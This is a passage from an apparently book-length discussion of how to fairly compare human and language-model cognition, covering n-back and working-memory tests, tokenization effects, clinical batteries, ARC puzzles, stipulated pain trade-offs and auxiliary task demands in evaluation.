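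A network can also go wrong by representing each pair as a unit, so that "B and C" shares nothing with "C and D". It can then memorise any set of answers but has no basis for choosing between B and D. Most networks fall somewhere between these extremes. When Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned language models on ordered pairs, the models applied the order to new pairs, but if one of the training pairs contradicted the order, they made systematic errors of the kind the theory predicted.

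So language models can pass a version of the test in which they learn the order through repeated training, as the pigeons did. Russin and colleagues directly compared this kind of learning with reasoning from written premises, in both people and models. Forty adults learned the order of seven pictures from feedback, with clues on the screen for most of the training. They then took one test on those pictures with the clues blanked out and another on new pictures with the clues showing.

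With the learned pictures, people did better on items that were further apart, which is the usual symbolic distance effect. With the new pictures the effect reversed. People answered less accurately and more slowly as the distance grew, as we would expect if they were joining premises one step at a time. The same people produced both patterns, so the effect depends on whether the test-taker already knows the order or has to work it out, rather than on species.

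For language models, Russin and colleagues replaced the trained pictures with orders the models would have learned in training, such as countries by population. The new premises were about the heights of people with common names. Of 18 models, 15 showed the human pattern: as the items got farther apart in the order, the models did better on familiar orders and worse on new ones. When the models could write out their reasoning first, they did better on the new premises, and 18 of 19 needed more text for items that were farther apart. Small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, also showed both effects when the team trained them from scratch.

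The models tested had downloadable weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so the results do not describe the strongest models of 2026. The results also differ from those for GPT-4o, which found distant items easier even with the premises in the prompt. The order of the premises may explain the difference. Russin and colleagues shuffled them, but if a prompt lists them from largest to smallest, a model can use an item's place in the list as a clue to its rank.

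The team also tested the mechanism in a way that isn't possible with people. In one model, Qwen3-32B, they erased the part of its internal representation that tracked rank in a familiar order, and the model then did worse on familiar orders but could still reason from new premises. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, the components that retrieve information from elsewhere in the text, had the opposite effect. These results are much better evidence for two separate mechanisms than the accuracy scores alone. Russin and colleagues compare them with results from the rats with hippocampal damage and from patients with prefrontal cortex damage, who could not put names in order when the premises were scrambled. The resemblance is suggestive, but a similar failure after damage does not mean that the damaged parts work alike.

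Russin and colleagues know of no animal that has shown the reversed distance effect, which may mean that only humans, among animals, join premises step by step. But animals have usually spent many sessions learning one order, and people also show the ordinary effect after that kind of training. Phillips's version with the red dots would give a monkey new premises and no time to practise. If the monkey's accuracy then fell with distance, that would be good evidence that it was reasoning from the premises.

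## Turning a test into text or images for an AI model

To measure digit span, a psychologist reads out numbers, about one a second, and asks the person to repeat them. The person hears each number only once, so they have to remember it. A language model usually gets the same numbers as a line of text, which is still part of its input when it answers. The text version therefore doesn't require the model to hear the numbers, keep up with them, or use the memory that the test is meant to measure.

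Conversion also adds demands unrelated to the capacity being tested. A model may have to read a picture as rows of characters, answer in an exact format, or add numbers that a tokenizer has split into irregular pieces. A converted test can therefore be easier than the original in one respect and harder in another, and the score reflects both effects.

### The n-back task

In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. In 2-back, the sequence k, t, k ends with a match. The person has to remember the last two letters, compare each new letter with the older one, then replace the older one with the new one. Most people do much worse by 3-back.

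All the earlier letters remain in a language model's input, and the model can use its attention heads to access any of them. If the task were difficult only because letters are hard to hold in mind, a model should do as well on 10-back as on 1-back.

In the first study, *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sequences of 24 letters, one letter per message. They measured d′, which shows how well a test-taker tells matches from non-matches and is 0 for guessing. They had chosen a d′ of about 1 as the sign of a capacity limit, and GPT-3.5 fell to that level at 3-back. They concluded that ChatGPT had a working memory limit strikingly like ours, and suggested that some of the underlying mechanisms might be similar.

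Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models were doing the wrong task. To check, they had each model name the earlier letter it was using for comparison.

| Model | Right letter, 1-back | Right letter, 2-back | Right letter, 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
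| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen nearly always named the letter one step back when given 2-back instructions. A psychologist who saw a person do this would assume the person had misunderstood and explain the task again. Hu and Lewis did the same with Qwen, giving it ten short practice rounds with corrections, but it never got two rounds in a row right. Gemma started with the right task but had drifted towards 1-back by about halfway through. It became more likely to give 1-back answers as they accumulated in the conversation.

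At 10-back, Llama named the right letter 57% of the time, and 72% after worked examples that built up from 1-back. Its accuracy at judging match or non-match was 72% without those examples, but that is only slightly better than always answering "different", which would score 67% because two-thirds of the letters were non-matches. GPT-3.5's poor score at 3-back is weak evidence of a memory limit, because much of the trouble was in understanding the task or sticking to it.

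But Llama did get worse as n rose, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. This time the text showed the correct answers to all earlier letters, so a model's own mistakes could not affect its later answers. The median d′ still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back. Like people, the models also tended to mistake *lures* for matches. In 2-back, they answered "match" to 79% of lures that were one step off, such as a letter that had appeared three steps back, and to only 4% of other non-matches.

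People and models share this behavioural signature, but two mechanisms could produce it. A model might attend to the wrong letter, or it might attend to the right one and have the other letters interfere with its decision. Gong tested these explanations inside the networks. When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads were focused away from the right letter only 7 to 16% of the time, depending on n. Sharpening their focus hardly helped, but blurring the identities of the other letters raised d′ in 42 of 43 comparisons, by a median of 0.60.

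Some theories of human working memory also attribute errors to interference, so the n-back task may measure part of the same thing in people and in these models. It does not measure how much the models can hold, because a model that has the whole sequence in its input cannot lose a letter altogether, as a person can.

The models Gong studied are small and mostly old. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were close to perfect on all ten, including the n-back task up to 3-back. Every model could repeat twenty digits, while people averaged 6.88. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memories usually made little difference.

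Putting the memory limit back worked better. Wang and colleagues let a model see the material, write notes in at most four slots, and then answer from the notes alone. Its scores became much more like people's, especially on the working memory tasks, but it often forgot different things. That is unsurprising, because a slot could hold a free-form summary, which allows more than a person can keep in mind.

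An adaptation can also make a test too easy. When Hu and Lewis had models write out the last few letters before each answer, even the weak models improved greatly. A person would not have time to recite them all, so Hu and Lewis treated this as a different task and reported the results only for comparison.

### The same grid as characters and as a picture

A *multimodal model*, which takes in images as well as text, allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can change only the input format while keeping the task and the model the same. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a spatial n-back task, in which an X moves around a grid. The model received the same sequences as rows of typed characters and as pictures, and it did worse with pictures at every n.

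The model's lower n-back scores with pictures don't seem to result from trouble seeing the X. When Liang and colleagues showed it one grid and asked for the row and column of the X, it was right 77 to 82% of the time with pictures and 54 to 70% with text.

Models may have had a shortcut in the text version, because two typed grids with the X in the same place are identical strings of characters. A model can match them without working out where the X is. Liang and colleagues did not test whether this happened, though Gong, Wan and Wang had added random symbols to some of their grids in 2023 to prevent such matching. If models relied on it, the text version was hardly a spatial test.

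In the picture version, the model's preference for "match" fit the 1-back rule most closely, whether the instructions asked for 1-back, 2-back or 3-back. Its low scores on 2-back and 3-back therefore don't measure spatial memory any better than Qwen 1.5's low scores measured memory for letters.

### How numbers are split

Before a language model processes text, a program splits the text into *tokens*, chunks that the model receives as single units. Characters that often occur together tend to share a token, so "100" may be a single token in which the three digits aren't marked separately. Voudouris and colleagues give 100,100,100 + 999,999 as an example of a sum that this makes harder.

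Suppose the program cuts numbers into threes, and the sum is 8765432 + 5432109.

| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from the left | 876 543 2 | 543 210 9 | 141 975 41 |
| Cut from the right | 8 765 432 | 5 432 109 | 14 197 541 |

When the numbers in 8765432 + 5432109 are cut into three-digit chunks from the right, each chunk of the answer comes from the two chunks above it, plus any carry. 432 + 109 is 541, and 765 + 432 is 1,197, which leaves 197 and carries 1. When the numbers are cut from the left, the chunks no longer line up. 876 + 543 is 1,419, but the first chunk of the answer is 141, and the 9 has to go into the next one. A person doing the sum on paper sees separate digits and doesn't have this problem.

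In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that splitting numbers into groups of digits starting from the right could greatly improve models' arithmetic. Voudouris and colleagues take this as a sign that the models could do arithmetic all along. The inference is a good one, because the new splits remove an auxiliary demand without doing any of the adding or carrying.

### Two clinical batteries given to chatbots

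Clinicians' tests come with *norms*, tables that show how a score compares with other people's, which makes it tempting to give the tests to chatbots. Two teams did so in 2024.

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) used the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. They had to treat its parts differently.

| Part of the test | Subtests | Conversion |
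|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Similarities, Vocabulary, Information, Comprehension | Typed as text |
| Working memory | Digit Span, Arithmetic, Letter–Number Sequencing | Typed as text |
| Perceptual reasoning | Matrix Reasoning, Visual Puzzles, Figure Weights, Picture Completion | Images, for multimodal models only |
| Perceptual reasoning | Block Design | Dropped, because it requires moving real cubes |
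| Processing speed | Symbol Search, Coding, Cancellation | Dropped, because no conversion would stay close enough to the original |

The researchers could not calculate a full IQ score without the speed tests. They also cut the line saying that a problem could be repeated only once, because models kept asking for the repeat instead of answering. They kept phrases such as "Listen", and one model replied that it was listening.

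Most of the models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile in working memory and the 98th in verbal comprehension. In perceptual reasoning, the multimodal models scored between the 0.1th and 10th percentiles.

The working memory percentile has no clear meaning because it ranks models that could read the digits while answering against people in their late twenties who had heard them once. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full context gave the models an advantage on some subtests. The verbal scores are easier to defend, since people and models both draw on what they learned earlier to define a word. The low scores on the picture tests don't show whether the models misread the shapes or reasoned badly about them.

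The other test was the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short dementia screen scored out of 30, with 26 or above usually considered normal. In *Age against the machine*, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave it to five chatbots for the *BMJ*'s traditionally light-hearted Christmas issue. They typed the questions, with the same instructions that patients get. Only ChatGPT 4o reached 26. The others showed what Dayan and colleagues called signs of mild cognitive impairment, and older versions tended to do worse, as older patients do.

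Moving this test to a chat window affects its items very differently. Saying what a train and a bicycle have in common and counting down from 100 in sevens stay much the same. To recall five words after a delay, a model can look back at the conversation, so it is odd that both Gemini models failed this item. A chatbot needs a calendar and a location to answer questions about the date or the city. It needs a hand or some substitute to tap at every letter A, copy a cube, draw a clock, or join circles with a line. In its announcement of the study, BMJ Group (2024) reported that every model failed the tasks that required visual abstraction and executive function.

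When a retired teacher draws a clock with its numbers crowded on one side, the mistake is worrying because she used to be able to draw one correctly. A chatbot that can't draw a clock may never have been able to, and an earlier version of a program hasn't declined with age. The cut-off score can mislead even when the test is given to people. In *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, a study of people from ethnic minorities in Britain, all the participants were cognitively healthy, but only 52.5% scored in the normal range on the Montreal test, compared with 96.5% on another dementia screen.

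### Newer tests with pictures

Multimodal models have improved a lot since 2024. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on text and picture versions of three tests. The best models matched or beat people on the text versions. Models generally did worse with pictures, although some reached the human range on a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning.

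One of the tests, Spatial Working Memory, asks the player to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. A person has to remember which boxes those are, but the models were given a record of all their past moves. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that this removes only the need to hold information, which is half of working memory, and that the models still have to do the other half, using and updating that information.

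They also tested eleven people on both versions, which few researchers do. People scored 0.90 out of 1 without the record and 0.98 with it. They evidently found the information easy to use once they didn't have to remember it, so a score close to 1 with the record is little evidence that a model can do what makes the original test hard.

When the models saw only pictures of the boxes, GPT-5 scored 0.63, and adding a text description raised this to 0.99. The description made the same information easier to read, so GPT-5 may have had trouble reading the pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude, however, that people struggle to remember while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. To try to separate the two explanations, they counted naming a nonexistent box as a failure to read the display and reopening an empty one as a failure to keep track. But a model that misread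 the picture could easily reopen an empty box too.

In Haznitrama and colleagues' matrix puzzles, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. People averaged 81% on the picture version in an earlier study, but nine people who tried the new text version got 43%. Haznitrama and colleagues maintain that both versions measure *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, because this ability is by definition independent of format. But a definition cannot establish what a particular test measures. The text version also used new puzzles made from strings of characters, so the gap reflects different items as well as a different format.

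### Coloured grids and arrays of numbers

The best-known puzzles of this kind are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on knowledge he thinks people have from very early in life, for example that the world contains objects, some groups are larger than others, and one thing can be inside another.

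People see the colours, while models nearly always get an array of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and so on. A vertical red line on a three-by-three black grid becomes three rows that each read 0 2 0. A person sees the line at once, but in the text other characters separate the 2s, and the model has to work out from their positions that they touch. The digits also add relations that the colours don't have, such as 3 being larger than 2.

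In 2023, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* noted that comparing people who saw pictures with models that got text might be unfair. The question became more pressing when an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a set of ARC puzzles given as digits.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked whether such scores showed the kind of abstraction that Chollet had in mind. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each model had to produce the finished grid and also state the rule in words. These are the results when the models could also write and run Python code:

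| | Correct grid from digits | Correct grid from images | Intended rule from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not comparable |

With digits, o3 did slightly better than people did with pictures, but the rules look less similar than the scores. In one puzzle, the answer is the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers, put them in order and take the second smallest. This fits all the examples and gives the right answer, but it ignores position and relies on the numerical order of digits that were only meant to label colours.

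Melanie Mitchell, a member of the team, summarized the rule results in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. When the grid was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The team later counted 686 intended rules out of 914 (75%) for the three models together, and 2,212 out of 2,456 (90%) for people. These counts exclude answers with no clear rule, which made up about a fifth of people's correct answers.

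A stated rule may not be the one that produced the grid, but the team found that the two agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined. A more serious worry is that the test-taker and the channel changed together. People who saw only the digits might also start sorting them by size, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Jan Deręgowski and Serpell's experiment with toys and photographs of the same toys would be a good model for such a study. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that high scores on digits show humanlike abstraction, and their evidence does count against that claim, whatever people would do with digits.

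A researcher who looked only at finished grids would overestimate the models' abstraction when the puzzles are given as digits and underestimate it when they are given as images. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, and they had to answer in digits, so even a model that understood the puzzle had to translate every colour into a number. Access to Python raised o3's score on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could run image-processing software on the picture.

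#### Familiar digits and familiar puzzles

If the digits are only labels, replacing them with other labels should not change a model's score. Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as ! and & in the original ARC puzzles and in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. In two runs on the original puzzles, GPT-5.2's scores fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 they fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. That is likely, but symbols may also be harder for a model to process for reasons unrelated to these puzzles, as the trouble with tokens suggests.

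ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so a related risk is *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore wrote a program that generates new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Each puzzle has ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

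If a model always either grasped a puzzle's rule completely or missed it completely, getting 63% of grids right would mean solving 63% of puzzles in full. If it instead had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would solve about 1% of puzzles. The real figure lies between the two, so the models often had a rule that worked for only some grids, or made slips in applying a good one. Even with slips alone, someone who understood every rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would solve only about 60% of the puzzles.

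Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the puzzles. These clustered mainly by what the solver had to do to the objects, such as recolour or move them, and much less by concepts like "inside and outside". The models seem to form abstractions that carry over between puzzles, but these mostly differ from the ones the test's designers used to organise the puzzles.

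#### ARC-AGI-3

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the still grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games and that the leading models scored under 1%.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a *test setup* adapted for OpenAI's models. A test setup is the prompt, input format, tools and memory used to run a model on a test. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. ARC Prize verified the 100% result, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

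Nearly thirty points therefore depended on the setup. The 100% score shows that Astra can solve the games under some conditions. It is also the better estimate of Astra's ability to learn an unfamiliar game if the adaptation only removed an auxiliary demand, by helping Astra keep track of what it had already seen. But if the adaptation supplied a way of exploring, it did part of what the test was supposed to measure. Neither score shows which concepts Astra used. Researchers would have to investigate that separately, as Beger and colleagues did for ConceptARC.

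### Tests that lose their stakes

Some tests work only because they put the test-taker in a real situation. In the marshmallow task, a child has to sit in front of a treat without eating it. A chatbot can say it would prefer two marshmallows in fifteen minutes to one now, but it has no appetite to resist and doesn't have to wait.

The same problem affects a test biologists use to look for signs of pain in animals. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported that hermit crabs given small electric shocks inside their shells were less likely to leave if the shell was a kind they preferred. A simple reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell, so this trade-off is some evidence that the crab weighs the shock against other things it needs.

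Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues adapted the idea for language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024). They told each model to score as many points as possible in a simple game. In one version, the prompt added that the highest-scoring choice would cause the model pain, and they varied how bad the pain would be. In another, a choice worth fewer points would bring pleasure. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, gave up points once the pain or pleasure passed some level in at least one version. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain however mild it was.

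The pattern resembles the crabs', but the crabs received real shocks, while the experimenters only told the models about pain. Unlike the crabs, the models had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people put up with mild pain for a reward and avoid severe pain. A model could make the same choices on behalf of a character in a story. Keeling and colleagues did not conclude that any of the models felt pain.

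One useful control would replace the pain with a made-up penalty, such as "seven units of blick". If the model gave up points just as readily to avoid that, it would be responding to any penalty the prompt described as bad. If it gave up points only to avoid pain, it would show only that it knows how people treat pain, which nobody doubts. Either way, the model would lose only points in a game. To give it more to lose, an experimenter would need a penalty that really was bad for the model, and there is no agreement on what that would be, or whether anything could be.

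## Instructions, practice and ways of answering

Even when every test-taker gets the same questions, the tester has to decide how to explain the task, how much practice to allow, what form the answers should take and how long the test-taker can work. Each decision can add or remove auxiliary demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain how these demands differ from difficulty. Using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic itself harder. Turning the sums into word problems adds a reading demand, even if the arithmetic stays the same.

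Whether a requirement is an auxiliary demand depends on the test-taker as well as the test. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) counts a requirement as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers the test-taker's performance. Having to press a key to answer doesn't lower an adult's score, but it may well lower a two-year-old's. Researchers therefore can't assume that a requirement is trivial for a language model because it is trivial for them.

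### Matching the conditions for people and machines

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should compare people and machines as carefully as psychologists compare adults and babies. Babies look longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys as if they didn't know this, but that may show only that they have poor control of their hands, which they hardly need for looking.

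Firestone described three ways to match the conditions, using studies of neural networks that classify images. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a network label it as something completely different. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, then looked for changes that still fooled them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the researchers had to alter the picture so much that people who glimpsed it saw a dog too. Some of the original difference had come from the eye rather than from how people and networks interpret what they see.

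Researchers can also test people under the same limits as a machine. Some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. No person would describe the patterns that way, but a network has to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, people's choices matched the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

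Sometimes a fair comparison needs different materials for each group. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a certain size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Networks declined gradually on the same patches, which researchers had chosen by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy also dropped sharply, so the gradual decline may not reflect a basic difference in how people and networks see. This result supports a claim about the shape of the decline, but it cannot show whether people or networks are better at recognising patches, because each had its own set.

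Matching the conditions can also confirm that people and machines differ. Nine networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem of this kind, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone considered all three kinds of mismatch and found that none explained the gap. These networks were far simpler than today's multimodal models, so the result is weak evidence about current AI.

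### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. A researcher can therefore test a model's grammar without asking it anything. If the model gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", it has the contrast right. The researcher can instead show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better. To answer, the model also has to understand the question and connect its preference to the right number.

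Hu and Frank compared methods with more and fewer demands on 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

| Capacity | More demanding method | Less demanding method | Did the gap shrink reliably in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word | Ask what comes next | Read the word's probability directly | Yes (p = .005) |
| Grammar | Ask which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = .046) |
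| Analogies between digit patterns | Produce the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = .009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Produce the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | No |

The less demanding method generally gave better results, usually with the largest improvement for small models. The Pythia models were an exception, because on several tasks the gap between the methods was fairly similar across model sizes. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training. On word prediction and analogies, the less demanding method detected ability earlier, just as a baby can look towards a named object before she can say its name.

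A gap between the methods can come from guessing rather than from one method hiding an ability. A model without the ability could get half of the two-option questions right by guessing, but almost none right if it had to produce the answer. This could explain some of the gap in the last two rows. The grammar comparison avoids the problem because guessing gives 50% under either method. Word prediction also avoids it, because both methods measure the probability of the same word. Those two results are therefore better evidence that being asked a question was itself an obstacle.

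None of the 13 models had any fine-tuning, including the training that teaches a chatbot to answer questions. The gap is probably smaller for the leading models of 2026, but it may be impossible to measure in them because companies often don't let outsiders see the probabilities.

#### Why people have no exact equivalent

Researchers can't directly read the probability a person assigns to a sentence, as they can with a language model. Hu and Frank suggest that the closest human measure is how quickly someone reacts to a word. Like measuring how long babies look at something, this doesn't require anyone to understand a question. But reaction times also depend on tiredness and attention, whereas a model's probabilities are the exact numbers a program uses to pick the model's words. If researchers read probabilities from a model but ask people for judgements, only the people face the added demand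 of understanding a question.

Evelina Leivada and her colleagues object that comparing the probabilities of two sentences holds models to a lower standard than people, who can judge a sentence by itself. If probabilities reveal grammatical knowledge, they argue, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a model that knows the grammar need not have such a threshold. They write the probability of a sentence s as

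P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

Here m is a message someone might want to express, and g is whether they express it grammatically. The sum covers every message, expressed grammatically or not. A sentence can therefore be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because people rarely have reason to say it.

Suppose people write about "the moon" a thousand times as often as "the moons", and leave the "s" off the singular verb one time in a hundred. "The moon emerge" would then be about ten times as probable as "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. GPT-2, a 2019 model, did give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. Comparing "The moon emerges" with "The moon emerge" avoids the problem because the two sentences have the same message and differ only in grammar.

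This is a good defence of comparing matched pairs. It shows that the lack of a threshold is weak evidence against grammatical knowledge, but not that a model can judge single sentences as people do. To test that, a researcher should ask people and models for the same judgement.

### Giving both sides the same preparation

Sentences with nested clauses are hard to follow. In "The dog that the cats that the boy feeds chase barks", the reader must match "barks" to "dog" across two other nouns and verbs. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at this kind of agreement.

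As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave models a prompt with a few examples, to stand in for this preparation, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. The original gap was therefore poor evidence that models could not handle nesting. The success on deeper sentences is evidence only about the models, since people with the same training might have managed those sentences too.

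Researchers can also match the conditions by changing what people are allowed to do. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, revisited a study in which people had outperformed language models on questions about short, convoluted statements. A typical item is a statement of who kissed whom, phrased in several ways, followed by a question about whether Mary was kissed. They gave the same items to 120 people, half of whom could reread the statement while answering.

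| Test-taker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 100% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |

Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading a more natural test of comprehension, and conclude that the earlier study overestimated people. But a model still has the statement in its input when it answers, so its conditions are closer to those of the people who could reread, and those people did slightly better than GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-4, but not the one with o1, therefore depends on whether the tester wants natural conditions for people or equal access to the text.

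The wording of the instructions can also decide what counts as a right answer. The earlier study listed seven sentences with the judgements a linguist would give, such as that "Dogs dogs dog dogs" is grammatical. When Goldberg and colleagues asked people to rate the sentences on a seven-point scale, that one averaged only 2.08, and the average ratings disagreed with six of the seven expert judgements. GPT-4o rated new sentences of the same kinds much as ordinary people had rated the originals, but when it was asked for the ratings professional linguists would give, it agreed with the experts on five of the seven.

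A researcher who compared GPT-4o only with the experts could have reported that it lacked a human sense of grammar, even though most people would have failed too. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of what people can do, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". The easiest way to avoid it is to give people the same test with the same instructions.

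### Can a person and a model start equal?

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, set stricter conditions. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills. A fair comparison therefore needs tasks that both systems can learn, a fixed level of skill that both can reach, and similar prior knowledge. The more intelligent system reaches that level with less experience, so comparing the systems' best scores would not compare their intelligence.

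Suppose a researcher invents a card game that a person and a language model can both play by typing, and sets a target of winning 70% of games. This could meet the first two conditions, but the third is much harder to meet because the person has played other games since childhood and the model has learned from a huge number of rulebooks and discussions of strategy.

In principle, a researcher could correct for this. Roughly, Chollet scores each task as

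skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose the person needs 30 units of experience to reach the target and the model needs 10, with everything in the numerator equal. If the person's prior knowledge counts as 20 units and the model's as 100, the totals are 50 and 110, so the person is more efficient. If the model's prior knowledge counts as only 30 units, its total is 40 and the model is more efficient. The ranking depends on the amount of prior knowledge, which nobody knows how to measure. Chollet defines it by the length of the shortest program that would solve the task, which no general method can calculate, and he accepts that measuring it fully would be impractical.

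Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, and listing the knowledge a test assumes. Two versions of one model, trained on nearly the same data, could come close to meeting this condition, but a person and a current language model cannot. New games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, at least ensure that neither knows the particular rules beforehand. Researchers can use them to compare how quickly each learns a game given everything it already knows, which is useful but does not measure intelligence in Chollet's sense.

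### When a tester helps too little or too much

Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases that favour humans. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is treating a model's failure as proof that it lacks the capacity. They think AI researchers question a model's successes more readily than its failures, partly to avoid treating machines as people.

Sometimes a model has a capacity, but something inside it prevents correct answers. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. At one stage, the network had developed a general method but still got new sums wrong because memorised answers interfered. Further training removed the memorised answers. Someone who saw only the wrong answers at that stage would have concluded that the network had no method, and changing the instructions would not have revealed one.

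*Mechanistic chauvinism* means dismissing a model's success because it reached the answer by an unfamiliar route. The argument against it is that competence depends on whether a procedure works on new cases, not on whether it resembles ours. By this standard, a model that adds by an unfamiliar but general procedure can add, while a model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums cannot, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

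We define addition by its results, so any method that gives the right sums counts. This is less clear for capacities that we define partly by how the task is done. For example, a model that repeats a list by looking back at its input has not shown working memory. This judgment isn't biased toward humans, since a person who peeked at the list would fail for the same reason.

The opposite danger is that a tester helps the model until it passes, then credits the model with the result. Chollet warns that developers can give a model skill at a task through enough built-in knowledge or training data. A tester can do the same on a smaller scale with a prompt. If the prompt for a logic puzzle explains which premises to combine, the model may only have to fill in the answer. The tester may not realize how much the prompt helps, just as von Osten sincerely believed that he was only asking Clever Hans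 questions.

Controls can separate these cases. In the test with nested sentences, a researcher could give one group of models examples with nesting and another group examples in the same format without it. If both kinds helped equally, the examples probably just made the task clear. If only the nested examples helped, the models may have copied a pattern, and the researcher should try sentences that the pattern does not fit. The researcher could also give the prompt to a weak model that fails every other test of grammar. If that model passed too, the prompt would probably explain the result.

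### Time, attempts and tools

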